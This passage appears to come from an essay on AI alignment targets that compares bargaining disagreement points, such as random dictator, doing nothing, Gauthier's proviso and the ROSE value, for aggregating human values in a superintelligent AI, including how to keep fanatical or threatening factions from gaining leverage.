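Greaves and Cotton-Barratt looked for a fact that would identify the right disagreement point when the bargainers are moral theories in one person's head, and found none. Theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what would happen if utilitarianism and common-sense morality failed to reach a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the task is to choose a disagreement point that makes the whole method produce satisfactory advice. We may then reject a disagreement point because it gives fanatics power. But if we do, we can't cite the fact that the method limits fanatics' power as independent evidence in its favour, since we chose the disagreement point to produce that result.

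People really do walk away from negotiations, but even their fallback is less fixed than the theory assumes. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, points out that what happens to people outside a negotiation often depends on how they behaved in it. If someone makes a vicious threat during a business meeting, the other party may go to the police instead of going home. Nash discussed this limitation in 1953, three years after his original paper. In *BATNAs in negotiation* (2017), the negotiation scholar James Sebenius similarly objects to defining a BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement") as an option independent of the other side, because in many relationships each side's alternative depends on the other's.

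Nobody walks away from an imaginary negotiation. But how people live now, and how their lives would go if nobody built the AI, are still matters of fact. These facts supply better candidates for the no-deal outcome than facts about moral theories do, but they don't determine which candidate to use.

### A lottery, or everyone's worst outcome

The random-dictator point has two advantages. A designer can calculate it knowing only what people prefer and how many hold each preference, without asking who owns what or who has the larger army. It also gives every person the same chance of being chosen as dictator. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad, proposed that a powerful AI's plans should come from a Nash bargain among all the stakeholders, with the random-dictator point as the outcome if they reach no deal.

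Another problem, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention in a footnote, is that the lottery is well defined only if each party has a single favourite outcome. A moral theory that ranks every possible world may have one, but a woman who cares about her family and her garden, and is indifferent to what happens in the next galaxy, has an enormous number of equal favourites. Some of these would be dreadful for other people, so the designer would have to say which favourite she picks if she wins.

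Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main candidate is the "anti-utopia" point, which gives each party the utility of its own worst available outcome, even if no single outcome is that bad for everyone. Its appeal is that it excludes no outcome in advance, because every available outcome is at least this good for every party. When only two outcomes are available and two parties disagree about which is better, the Nash solution from this point gives each outcome a probability equal to its supporter's weight. If the choice were only between the good future and tribute, the punishers would get tribute with a probability of 1 percent, which is their share of the population.

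Adding hell to the list of outcomes ruins this result. The worst outcome for the others is now hell, at −100, while the worst for the punishers is still the good future, at 0. The others will now accept any probability of tribute up to 101, though certainty is only 1. One percent of 101 is 1.01, which is still above 1, so the punishers get tribute for sure. Listing hell as a possible outcome is enough to cause this, even though no deal that they reach includes it and nobody threatens it.

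In general, with *p* as the punishers' share of the population and *K* as the badness of hell, the probability of tribute from this starting point is

min(1, p(1 + K)).

Under the worst-outcome point, the term containing *K* is multiplied by *p* rather than by its square, as it is under the random-dictator point, so a small faction keeps far more of its power. If the punishers were one person in a thousand, they would get tribute with a probability of about 0.2 percent under the random-dictator point and 10 percent under the worst-outcome point. Until tribute becomes certain, its probability under the worst-outcome point is *K* + 1 times the punishers' share of the population, however small that share is.

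Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that worst cases can distort a bargain. In their example, Abdullah is awarding a philanthropic grant and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Three of the applications are reasonable. The fourth proposes to study migraine by injecting rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals. It scores −50 on the all-species theory, where the lowest score among the other three is 10, and on the humans-only theory it scores no higher than the worst of the other three. Nobody would fund the fourth application, but including it would lower the all-species theory's worst case and so weaken that theory's bargaining position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest counting only outcomes on the Pareto frontier when looking for each party's worst case. This excludes the rat study, because another application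 is better by both theories.

It doesn't remove hell, which stays on the frontier because the punishers like it best. The repair works only against horrors that nobody wants.

### Doing nothing, and the present state of the world

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow for a disagreement point that doesn't depend on the available options, such as doing nothing. This is appealing for an AI project because if people can't agree on what the machine should do, it would do nothing, and everyone could be sure that it would leave them no worse off than if nobody had built it.

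In the 1 percent example, suppose that doing nothing is the outcome if there is no deal, and that it is worth 0 to both groups. The punishers will then accept any probability of tribute above 0 and the others any probability below 1, so the solution is 1 percent. The punishers would still enjoy hell as much as before, but they lose their leverage because the others no longer risk hell if there is no deal. The solution would still be 1 percent if hell were a million times worse.

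The result depends heavily on the two zeros, however. The first is right only if the others would find a world without the AI no worse than one in which they get none of its benefits. That forecast could be wrong, because without this AI, somebody else might build a more dangerous one, or a war might break out. If the others rated a world without the AI at −10, while the punishers still rated it at 0, the probability of tribute would rise to 11 percent. The second zero is right only if the punishers object to an AI that spares everyone no more than they object to having no AI, and some of them may object to it strongly.

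A designer who distrusts forecasts could instead use the present state of the world, which guarantees that nobody ends up worse off than they are today. The present is easier to observe, and it is a familiar starting point because most contracts and treaties begin from what each side already has. But it also builds existing injustices into the bargain. Suppose the punishers already run a country where they persecute a minority, and because of this they rate the present at 0.1 on their scale, while the others rate it at 0.2. The punishers will now refuse any probability of tribute below 20 percent, and the solution gives them 21 percent. If they weren't persecuting anyone and rated the present at 0, they would get less than 1 percent, so this baseline rewards them for stopping something they should never have been doing.

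### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher David Gauthier dealt with this problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tries to derive morality from the bargains that rational people would strike and keep. In his example, slave-owners find guards and whips expensive, so they offer to free their slaves in return for continued service. Everyone seems to gain compared with the present, since the owners save money and the slaves escape the beatings. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to go on serving, because they agreed only under coercion that has now stopped.

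Gauthier therefore requires that nobody enter the bargain with an advantage gained by making someone else worse off. To test whether one person has worsened another's position, he compares it with what it would have been if the first person had been absent. A man who walks past a drowning stranger fails to help her but doesn't worsen her position, because she would have been drowning without him. If he pushed her in, he has worsened her position, and he can't then charge her for a rescue. Gauthier adapted this condition from John Locke's writing on property and called it the proviso.

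A designer could apply the proviso to the imagined lottery by letting the winner use the AI's resources for anything except hurting people. A punisher who won would then choose tribute, since hell is not allowed. The starting point becomes 0.99 for the others and 0.005 for the punishers. The punishers insist on at least a 1 percent chance of tribute and the others will allow at most 1 percent, so both sides can accept only a 1 percent chance. The result is the same as doing nothing, but the designer doesn't have to forecast anything.

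The proviso depends on a notion of being worse off that isn't simply each person's own utility. A punisher might complain that heretics make him worse off by existing, and by his own utility function he would be right. Gauthier avoids this complaint by assuming that bargainers take no interest in one another's interests, which is reasonable in a theory of markets but rules out punitive factions. A designer who applies the proviso to a population with punitive factions has to specify which effects on a person count as harm, and can't leave that to the bargainers.

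### A proportional share of resources

Another starting point gives each bargainer resources of its own. Michael Plant sketched this idea in 2022 as a way to handle moral uncertainty, and Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Plant, have since worked it out in detail as the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each moral theory receives a share of a person's resources in proportion to how probable that person thinks the theory is. Its representative may spend that share in any way the person could, and trades with the others only when both sides gain. If the representatives make no deals, each spends its own theory's share.

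In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's simplest case, Jane has a fortune to give away and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. The theories' representatives have nothing to offer each other, so Jane splits the money according to how much she believes each theory. None of the disagreement points that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered reliably produces this split.

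In a second case, the theories work against each other. Jane is now evenly torn between a utilitarianism that favours creating more happy people and an anti-natalism that holds it gravely wrong to create anyone. The first would give everything to a fertility programme and the second to contraception. On each theory's own scale, its preferred programme is worth 10 and the other is worth −10. If each theory's half of the money goes to its preferred programme, the two programmes cancel out and both theories end at 0. Malaria nets are worth 3 on both scales. Bargaining therefore leads to spending the whole fortune on nets.

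That compromise is attractive, but the representatives reach it because each would otherwise use its share to undo the other's work. The same mechanism rewards a party that would use its share to do damage. George, for example, is saving for his dream car and gives some weight to Peter Singer's view that he must send the money to save a child's life. The representative of Singer's view can plead with the representative of common sense but has nothing to trade, so George may spend the common-sense share on the car. If Singer's representative had wanted to wreck cars, it could have offered not to in exchange for a concession.

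Suppose that in the 1 percent example each person owns an equal share of the AI's resources and may spend it on anything. The others own 99 percent, which gives them 0.99. The punishers own 1 percent, which gives them 0.01, and spend it on tormenting the others. With hell at −100 and harm proportional to spending, this lowers the others' payoff by 0.01 × 100 = 1, to −0.01. These are the same numbers as for the random-dictator point, and they lead to the same 3 percent chance of tribute. The main difference is that failing to agree would now bring a small amount of torment for certain, instead of the lottery's small chance of full hell.

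Ownership could make things even worse than the lottery, because a dictator's odds can't exceed his share of the votes, while the harm a person can do may be out of proportion to his share of the resources. Suppose the first 1 percent of the AI's resources were enough to do half the damage of hell. Without a deal, the others would then face about −49, and the punishers would already have 0.5, which is as much as tribute is worth to them. To improve on that, the deal has to give the punishers all the resources and a 0.5 percent chance of hell.

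If the punishers could own their share but not spend it on hurting people, the starting point would be 0.99 for the others and 0.005 for themselves, and they would get a 1 percent chance of tribute. What protects the others is the restriction on use, as under Gauthier's proviso, and equal ownership adds nothing to it. (Dividing the future into separate territories is another way to impose such a restriction.)

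When a choice can't be divided into shares, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket. They imagine a flooding mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. A person is evenly torn between a view that counts every animal equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A coin toss between saving all the giraffes and saving all the canaries would be worth 15 to the first view and 7.5 to the second. Leaving both shafts open, which saves more than half of each group, is worth 16 and 8, so the two views' representatives agree on that. The approach is sensible, but the lottery is the random-dictator point again. A decision about what kind of superintelligence to build may well be indivisible too.

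| Starting point in the 1 percent example | Worth to the others | Worth to the punishers | Probability of tribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | −0.01 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Worst outcome for each party | −100 | 0 | 100% |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Present world, with persecution under way | 0.2 | 0.1 | 21% |
| Equal resources, usable for harm | −0.01 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Equal resources, not usable for harm | 0.99 | 0.005 | 1% |
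| Random dictator who may not harm anyone | 0.99 | 0.005 | 1% |

### When someone would rather have no AI than a merciful one

Doing nothing does well in the table because the punishers there, though they would like to see heretics suffer, don't object to an AI that lets heretics live in peace. Cederborg argues that in a real population some people would object, and that the bargain would then fail altogether.

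He first made the argument in reply to Critch, who had suggested looking for disagreement points in the boundaries that already separate living things from their surroundings. Critch's examples include skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. A fallback is meaningful only if it is safe from what happens in the negotiation, and for most people the safe place is home. So the natural disagreement point is that everyone withdraws behind their own boundary and leaves others alone. If no physical barrier or social convention protects a boundary, Critch asks whether people would have agreed to respect it behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which side of the boundary they would be on. If so, he suggests, they may already count as having agreed.

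Cederborg replied that no such agreement could include everyone. A man who believes heretics must suffer will reject any fallback that lets them stay safely at home, and a heretic will reject any fallback that doesn't. Both refusals are sincere, and a veil of ignorance won't reconcile the two men if they still hold their own values behind it. A veil that also hid the fanatic's values from him could produce agreement, but Cederborg thinks it would turn him into someone his original self would find abhorrent.

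This shows that a disagreement point based on boundaries can't rest on unanimous consent, but not that boundaries are a bad place to start. Cederborg writes that any tolerable fallback must be one that such a fanatic categorically rejects. His more practical objection is that an AI could hurt a person without crossing her boundary, by creating minds she would care about and tormenting them somewhere else.

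The same clash causes more trouble when a rule gives everyone a veto. Cederborg had objected to Davidad's proposal, arguing that a few fanatics would dominate any bargain that started from a random dictator. Davidad answered that his dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Hurting heretics would not qualify, since it leaves them worse off. This works well in the 1 percent example. A punisher chosen as dictator could demand tribute but not hell, and the probability of tribute falls to 1 percent.

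Cederborg's answer, which he developed in the discussion under his post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), needs only two people. Bob believes that anything as powerful as a superintelligent AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. He would rather have no AI than let an unethical one determine the fate of the world. Dave, whom Bob considers a heretic, strongly objects to being punished. If the AI punishes Dave, he is worse off than he would be without it, and if it spares him, Bob is worse off by his own values. Every possible action therefore makes someone worse off, so the set of Pareto improvements is empty, however many billions of people would gain and however clever the AI is.

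A commenter thought that generosity could solve this. For example, nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and a machine can make twenty more. The fanatic likes each cake he gets as much as he dislikes each cake that goes to a heretic. If he gets eleven of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 and loses 9, so everybody is better off. Fanatics and heretics already trade with each other in ordinary life, so enough personal benefit evidently outweighs their hostility. Cederborg accepts that this is true of most people, but his argument needs only one exception, and he doesn't consider Bob's views exotic. Many people believe that committing some particular outrage makes someone a bad person, whatever good they do afterwards, and many care intensely about bad people not being in charge.

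The commenter also doubted that Bob's view would survive extrapolation, and thought that delegates with unlimited time might find a way around it, such as creating a successor AI that was unable to punish anyone and so had no duty to. Cederborg replied that Bob would see building such a successor as another way of letting heretics go unpunished. He also argued that learning more facts would not change what Bob fundamentally values, and that a method that did rewrite Bob's values would have to do the same to everyone who resembled him. Neither side has much evidence about what extrapolation would do. Cederborg's position is easier to defend because it requires only one person like Bob among billions, but that person must still prefer the end of the world to a merciful AI after full reflection. Cederborg concedes that such people might not be common.

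The commenter's best suggestion was to change the baseline to a world in which the AI already exists but takes no action. Bob could then no longer object to a proposal on the grounds that it involves an unethical AI, since the baseline contains one too. Cederborg responded with Bob2, who agrees with Bob except that he thinks a machine that never acts isn't a person, and so doesn't regard it as unethical. Bob2 objects once the AI does anything that spares heretics. The commenter found Bob2 less convincing than Bob, and he does seem less convincing, but the example does show that for each adjustment of the baseline, someone with slightly different views could still object.

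Even an appalling baseline might not help, such as one Cederborg imagines in which the AI makes everybody feel as if they were on fire for as long as possible. Suppose Gregg and Jeff each consider it forbidden to improve a heretic's life, and their religions differ so much that every possible person is a heretic to at least one of them. Then relieving anybody's pain, including Gregg's or Jeff's own, violates the values of at least one of them. People this rigid must be extremely rare, and nobody would choose this baseline, but the case shows that the difficulty comes from giving everyone an absolute veto and that a worse baseline doesn't remove it.

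The veto can also arise when neither side wants to hurt anyone. In another of Cederborg's examples, Intef and Ahmose both follow the religion of ancient Egypt. Builders once used the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which has since fallen down too. Intef thinks an AI that can rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one, but there is only one set of stones. Each would rather have no AI than one that failed in this duty. Either demand would be trivial to satisfy without the other.

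If the set is empty, the AI does nothing and people go on as they would have without it, with whatever dangers that involves. This is a much milder failure than a hell. But a designer who had spent years on such a machine would be under great pressure to relax the rule, perhaps by ignoring the few people whom no offer could satisfy. Cederborg expects that the people who could only just be satisfied would then dominate the outcome.

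The 1 percent example supports his point. Suppose having no AI is still worth 0 to the others but is worth *c* to the punishers, where *c* measures how much they prefer it to an AI that gives everybody else a good future. At c = 0 they get a 1 percent chance of tribute. At c = 0.1 they get 21 percent, and at c = 0.4 they get 80 percent. At c = 0.5 only certain tribute is as good to them as having no AI. Above 0.5 they would accept only a deal that includes some chance of hell, and the others would be better off with no AI, so no deal exists. The punishers' share therefore rises steadily with *c* until no deal is possible. If the designer then leaves out everyone above 0.5, the people just below it can take nearly everything.

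## Designing bargaining so that threats do not pay

The punishers in the last two sections really want other people to suffer. A group that only wants resources could make strategic threats to try to win the same concessions, and a designer would at least want those threats not to work.

### Committing to a threat

Nash took the disagreement point as given in his 1950 paper, but in 1953 he let the two sides choose it. Each side commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two commitments together fix the disagreement point from which the Nash solution is calculated. Both sides can foresee this, so each picks its commitment for the effect on the deal and may choose something it would hate to carry out.

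The imagined lottery in a moral parliament is open to the same tactic. Suppose that the 1 percent are merely greedy, and rate tribute at 1 and both the good future and hell at 0. If they would use a winning ballot to choose tribute, the lottery is worth 0.99 to the others and 0.01 to them, and the weighted Nash solution gives them a 1 percent chance of tribute. Now suppose they commit their ballot to hell unless they get a deal. The lottery is then worth 0 to them, because they have given up their chance of tribute in it, and −0.01 to the others. The solution lies 1 percent of the way from 0 to 1.01, so the threat raises their chance of tribute only from 1 percent to 1.01 percent. If hell were 1,000 times as bad as the good future is good, the same threat would raise it to 10 percent.

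If a group makes up a share *p* of the population and *K* is the badness of hell, the group gets p²(1 + K) by bluffing and *p* by being honest. Bluffing is better for it when p(1 + K) is more than 1, which is also when an ordinary person would rather have nothing than face the punishers' lottery. Sincere punishers get p²(1 + K) + p(1 − p)/t, where *t* is the value they put on tribute. The first term comes from other people's fear of hell, which a bluffer can exploit just as well. The second compensates sincere punishers for the chance of hell they give up, so a bluffer has no claim to it.

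When the two sides can pay each other money, Nash's procedure becomes a single formula. Let *V* be the largest total the sides can achieve together, and let d₁ and d₂ be their payoffs if talks fail. Splitting the surplus equally gives side 1 a payoff of (V + d₁ − d₂)/2. Side 1 therefore wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible and side 2 wants it to be as small as possible, which makes the choice of threats a contest that one side wins exactly as much as the other loses. The outcome is the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value:

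CoCo₁ = ½ × max(U₁ + U₂) + ½ × val(U₁ − U₂).

Here max(U₁ + U₂) equals *V*, and val(U₁ − U₂) is the lead over side 2 that side 1 can guarantee itself in the contest.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022), a post by a pseudonymous mathematical writer, shows that this formula gives everyone a reason to invent worse ways of hurting people, even if nobody ever uses them. Suppose Tom gains the power to do Vera some harm. He doesn't care whether he does it, and she would pay $1,000 to avoid it. The best total is 0, which they get if he does no harm. In the contest, Tom would do the harm and lead by 0 − (−1,000) = 1,000. His CoCo value is therefore $500 and hers is −$500, so she pays him $500. If the harm cost him $100 to inflict, he would still collect $450.

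Adding more players does not remove the problem. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* models bargaining in which every possible set of players chooses a joint threat, and a settlement rule then determines the outcome. Only one settlement rule satisfies the paper's two axioms, and it is closely related to the Shapley value. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what he adds when the players join a group one at a time in random order. A player with a highly destructive weapon adds a lot to any group that might have to face the remaining players.

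The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of attractive axioms, so one of them must be at fault. Diffractor blames the axiom that having more options never lowers a player's payoff. To see how it leads to the $500, suppose Tom can only carry out his threat, and Vera has a button that would give both of them their CoCo values. She would press it. By the axiom, Tom can't do worse if he also has other options, such as leaving her alone. Removing Vera's button makes no difference, because the two could arrange the same outcome without it. Tom must therefore get at least $500. By the same reasoning, Vera must get at least −$500, and these amounts add up to the whole total.

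The mistake is in the step that gives Tom his other options. Vera might well pay a man who by nature could not avoid hurting her, but it doesn't follow that she should pay one who could choose not to. Similarly, suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken head straight for each other, and one car has no steering wheel. Any sensible opponent of that driver will swerve. If a mechanic fits a wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver take his turn at swerving, so the extra option leaves the driver worse off.

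### How much different rules reward weapons

Threats often require preparation, and some bargaining rules encourage more preparation than others. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies a model in which two sides claim the same land. Each side has some secure land and a fixed amount of labour, which it divides between making guns and producing goods. Guns improve a side's odds in a fight over the disputed land. Both sides prefer dividing that land to fighting, so the guns only influence how it is divided.

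They compared three rules. Split-the-surplus gives both sides the same gain over fighting. The other two use each side's ideal payoff, the most it could get while leaving its opponent no worse off than in a fight. Equal sacrifice makes both sides fall short of their ideals by the same amount. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its ideal gain over fighting.

When the two sides are identical, they make the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each side gets half the land under all three rules, so the guns are wasted, and welfare is highest under equal sacrifice and lowest under split-the-surplus. Sides arm most under split-the-surplus because a better fighting position directly gives them a larger share. Under equal sacrifice, arming helps a side only by lowering its opponent's ideal, and it also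 lowers the side's own ideal because labour spent on guns produces no goods. Anbarci and colleagues left out the Nash solution because it was hard to analyse, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai-Smorodinsky. When the sides are very unequal, they may not prefer the same rule.

Equal sacrifice would be hard to use for combining human values, because it compares one side's loss with the other's, and people's utilities have no common unit. This problem doesn't arise in the model, where both sides' payoffs are quantities of the same good. Kalai-Smorodinsky doesn't need a common unit, so we can try it on the 1 percent example.

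The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does badly here, giving a 51 percent probability of tribute where the weighted Nash solution gave 3 percent. From the random-dictator point, the others could gain at most 0.99 and the punishers at most about 0.49, and at 51 percent each side gets the same fraction of its maximum. The standard rule has no population weights, and adding more people who share the others' wishes does not change the fractions. It also heavily rewards bluffing, since the greedy group would raise its chance of tribute from 1 to 50 percent by committing its ballot to hell. A rule's moderate result between equal parties is therefore weak evidence of how it treats a tiny faction.

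### Counting only what each side would really do

Diffractor's first remedy keeps the equal split of the surplus but requires each side's fallback action to be the best response, by its own values, to the other's. Neither side would then regret its fallback if talks failed. Suppose again that hurting Vera would cost Tom $100. He wouldn't do it if he had no money to gain from the threat, so his fallback is to leave her alone, there is no surplus to split, and he gets nothing.

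Diffractor acknowledges that this leaves two problems. First, many games have several pairs of actions that are best responses to each other, and the rule doesn't specify which pair to use. In Chicken, for example, either driver could go straight while the other swerves. Second, with many players, what a coalition would get on its own depends on whether everybody else unites against it, splits into teams or acts separately.

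Models of bargaining through alternating offers have a similar difficulty. In Houba and Wen's *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model* (2007), two parties take turns making offers and choose how to act after each rejection, as a union does when it strikes between rounds of wage talks. Requiring every move to be in the mover's interest at the time rules out empty threats and narrows the possible outcomes, but generally not to a single deal. Many equilibria remain, including some with long and wasteful delays, even though both parties know everything about each other.

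The best-response fallback has a worse defect when the threatener is sincere. If Tom would enjoy hurting Vera, and the pleasure is worth $200 to him, his honest fallback is to hurt her, which gives him $200 and her −$1,000. Avoiding this saves the pair $800, and splitting that equally leaves Tom with $600. He doesn't need to be very malicious, since he would still get $500.50 if the pleasure were worth only $1 to him.

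Alternatively, fallbacks can set limits on the deal without being used to measure gains. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) distinguish between what a party has while no arrangement is in place and what it could get by leaving, alone or with allies. Their axioms yield a Nash solution that subtracts the first amount from each party's payoff but treats the second only as a minimum. They cite Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, who argued in 1989, partly from experiments, that a bargainer can credibly threaten to leave only if leaving would bring more than the proposed deal. In the earlier example, subtracting Ann's outside offer of 40 raised her share of 100 units from 50 to 70. Treating the offer as a minimum leaves her with 50, since nobody would believe that she would give up 50 to get 40.

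In Ray and Vohra's theory, a group's threats concern only what it can secure for its own members, so damage to outsiders doesn't count in itself. The theory wasn't designed for imaginary lotteries, but it suggests a rule for the 1 percent example. Doing nothing is the disagreement point, worth 0 to both sides, and each side can refuse any deal that is worse for it than the random-dictator lottery. Without the right of refusal, the punishers would get a 1 percent chance of tribute. With it, they refuse anything below 2 percent, so they get 2 percent, and they would get no more if hell were a million times worse. The greedy group gets 1 percent whether or not it threatens anyone.

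This improves on subtracting the lottery because it removes the leverage that comes from the victims' fear, but it can't remove the leverage that comes from the punishers' own wishes. If tribute were worth only a hundredth as much to them as hell, they would refuse anything less than certain tribute, and they would get it. The same would happen under any rule that guarantees them the value of the unrestricted lottery.

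### Refusing unfair offers

The victims could instead change how they respond. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, considers two players who play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if neither ever does. One player insists on a pattern that would give it 14 and the other 9. The second player would do better with 9 than with 8, but a player known to accept such offers will receive only such offers, so Yudkowsky thinks the second player should refuse.

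Flat refusal hurts both players when they honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose the other player believes that the fair division is 11 for you and 13 for it. If you give in, you reward it for having a self-serving idea of fairness. If you both refuse, you each fall to 8. Yudkowsky's solution is to accept something like 10 for you and 11 for it. You get less than you would by giving in, but the other player also gets less than the 12 it would have had by accepting your idea of fairness, so it has no reason to skew its idea of fairness in its own favor. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) extends this solution to many players by giving each a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

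In a later version of the rule, a person often accepts an unfair offer, but with a probability low enough that the proposer does not gain on average by making it. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on a split, and one proposes to keep $6. The other thinks $5 each is fair, so she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 he would have got for certain by making a fair offer. If he proposes to keep $9, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9.

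Vera can treat Tom the same way. If he demands $500 and carrying out the threat would cost him $100, she can pay with a probability just below one in six, so that he expects to lose money by threatening her. If carrying out the threat would cost him nothing, any chance of payment makes it worthwhile to threaten her, so she must never pay.

The rule is much weaker against a sincere punisher. If hurting Vera is worth $200 to Tom, he gets $200 worth of pleasure when she refuses to pay. Vera can hold him to that amount by always refusing to pay more, but she can't make him prefer to leave her alone for nothing. Yudkowsky's 2023 Arbital note specified that the 1 percent in his example want hell as a "genuine preference", so his earlier rule doesn't solve that case.

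Yudkowsky's rule does control mild malice. Commenters on the 2013 post discussed "petty sadists", who care mostly about their own payoff but slightly prefer that others do badly. One commenter had proposed that each player receive what the other considers fair for it. A player's own payoff then doesn't depend on how little it leaves for the other, so a petty sadist would leave as little as possible. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an unfair player lowers its own payoff too. In one of his schedules the acceptable outcomes run from (100, 100) to (98, 99) to (96, 98), so the second player loses one point for every two it takes from the first. A sadist in the second position gains nothing by being unfair if it values each point of the first player's loss at less than half a point of its own payoff, but one that values it more highly will still be unfair.

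One of those commenters also said that even the random dictator, supposedly the ideal of a procedure that can't be exploited, is open to threats, because anyone can threaten to be a worse dictator unless others make concessions. The greedy group's ballot is a threat of this kind, so a policy of refusing to give in to threats would work against it.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor then developed a replacement for the CoCo value, called the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction". It starts with the simplest case, in which only Tom can act and Vera can only pay. Vera finds out how much Tom could get from his favourite action, then pays him just enough to make the action with the highest total as good for him as his favourite, plus a cent. If he doesn't enjoy hurting her, his favourite action is worth 0 and she pays him at most a cent.

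Diffractor proved that in this simple case no other rule meets five conditions. Each player must get at least what it can guarantee itself, and duplicate options must make no difference. The players must not waste available gains. The player who acts must never lose by having more options, and gaining a threat it has no wish to carry out must not change the outcome.

When both players can act, a coin toss decides who moves first. The first mover picks an action and assumes that the other will simply do what is best for itself in response, unless paid to do something better for the pair. The first mover can therefore keep everything above the minimum payment. The most that side 1 can extract in this way is

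S₁ = max over side 1's actions of [max(U₁ + U₂) − max U₂],

where both maxima inside the brackets are over side 2's replies. Side 2 then proposes the best joint plan, guarantees side 1 this amount and keeps the rest. Averaging over the two orders gives

ROSE₁ = ½ × max(U₁ + U₂) + ½ × (S₁ − S₂).

The formula has the same form as the CoCo value, but it compares what each side could extract instead of how far each could get ahead by hurting the other. Buttons that destroy utility therefore have no effect. Suppose side 1 has a button that lowers side 2's payoff by $1,000 whatever else happens. Pressing it lowers both the total and side 2's best payoff by $1,000, so the difference between them, which is what side 1 can extract, stays the same. If side 1 moves second, it acts to maximize its own payoff, so it has no reason to press the button.

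A small liking for harm earns only a small payment, which is the ROSE value's main advantage over the best-response fallback.

| What hurting Vera is worth to Tom | CoCo value | Best-response fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$100 | $450 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | $500.50 | $500.50 | $1 |
| $200 | $600 | $600 | $200 |

In the last row, Tom is compensated for the pleasure he gives up, but gets nothing extra for the size of Vera's loss. If the pleasure were worth $1,500 to him, he would hurt her under all three rules, because she would not pay enough to stop him.

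Extending the value to more players took two attempts. Diffractor first divided the players into two teams in every possible way, applied the two-player rule to the teams, and used the Shapley value to share out the results. This method failed in an example about a group house containing a bomb, which counts as a player. Exploding is worth 0 to the bomb and not exploding is worth −1, while the residents lose far more if the house is destroyed. The calculation gave the bomb nearly −1, so it would explode and get 0 instead. The bomb's value was so low because any team it joined took over the burden of compensating it from the other team.

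The repaired version puts all the players in random order and lets each claim what it adds, after allowing for the minimum payments to later players. Each player then gets at least what it can guarantee itself and at most its highest payoff in the original game without side payments. For the bomb both limits are 0, so the residents must pay it exactly $1 however valuable the house is. The bomb is a simple example of a sincere punisher, and under the ROSE value the payment to it doesn't rise with its victims' fear.

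Some threats still work. The destructive buttons have no effect because they do the same damage whatever the victim does, but a threatener might find a way to spoil only the victim's options that he dislikes and leave the option of giving in untouched. Such conditional threats raise his ROSE value, but only in proportion to what he wants for himself. If he can gain $10 by a threat that would cost the victim $100, she pays about $10.

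The rule can also be too harsh on people who threaten nobody. A commenter described a baker who has already made a loaf and can give it to Alice or throw it away. He gets nothing from throwing it away, so under the ROSE value Alice pays him a cent. The rule treats his refusal to sell cheaply like any other threat to destroy something of value, and does not count the dollar he spent on ingredients. The commenter suggested that the baker phone Alice before baking and have her commit to paying $1.01. If there were only an even chance that she would want the loaf, she could commit to paying $2.02 if she did.

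### ROSE bargaining and the random dictator

In Nash's bargaining problems and in the 1 percent example, the parties have no money to pay each other with. Diffractor handles such cases with an imaginary currency, whose exchange rate is the rate at which one side's utility can be traded for the other's at the proposed deal. A deal is a ROSE point if both sides sacrifice equally, meaning that they fall short of their ideals by the same amount in this currency. A single problem can have several such points. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which to choose, and repeating this until little is left to argue about, but there is no proof yet that this works.

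In a comment, Diffractor mentions that ROSE points must be better than the random-dictator point. The full account of the theory confirms this for two players, provided that the dictator, chosen by a coin toss, may not push the loser below the disagreement point. So the guarantee by itself doesn't change the punishers' leverage, which depends on whether the disagreement point lets them demand hell.

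Diffractor worked out only the case of two equal players, which would give 1 percent of the population as much say as the other 99 percent. In the calculation here, each side moves first with a probability equal to its share of the population, so a side's sacrifice counts in proportion to its numbers. Tribute raises the punishers' utility by 0.5 and lowers the others' by 1. If *q* is the probability of tribute, the others therefore sacrifice *q* in expected utility, and one unit of the punishers' utility is worth two units of the others' in this range.

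Suppose first that the disagreement point is doing nothing, at 0 for both. The most the punishers can demand is tribute, worth 0.5, and they fall short of it by 0.5 − 0.5q. The condition is

0.99 × q = 0.01 × 2 × (0.5 − 0.5q),

which gives q = 0.01. Sincere punishers have no leverage here.

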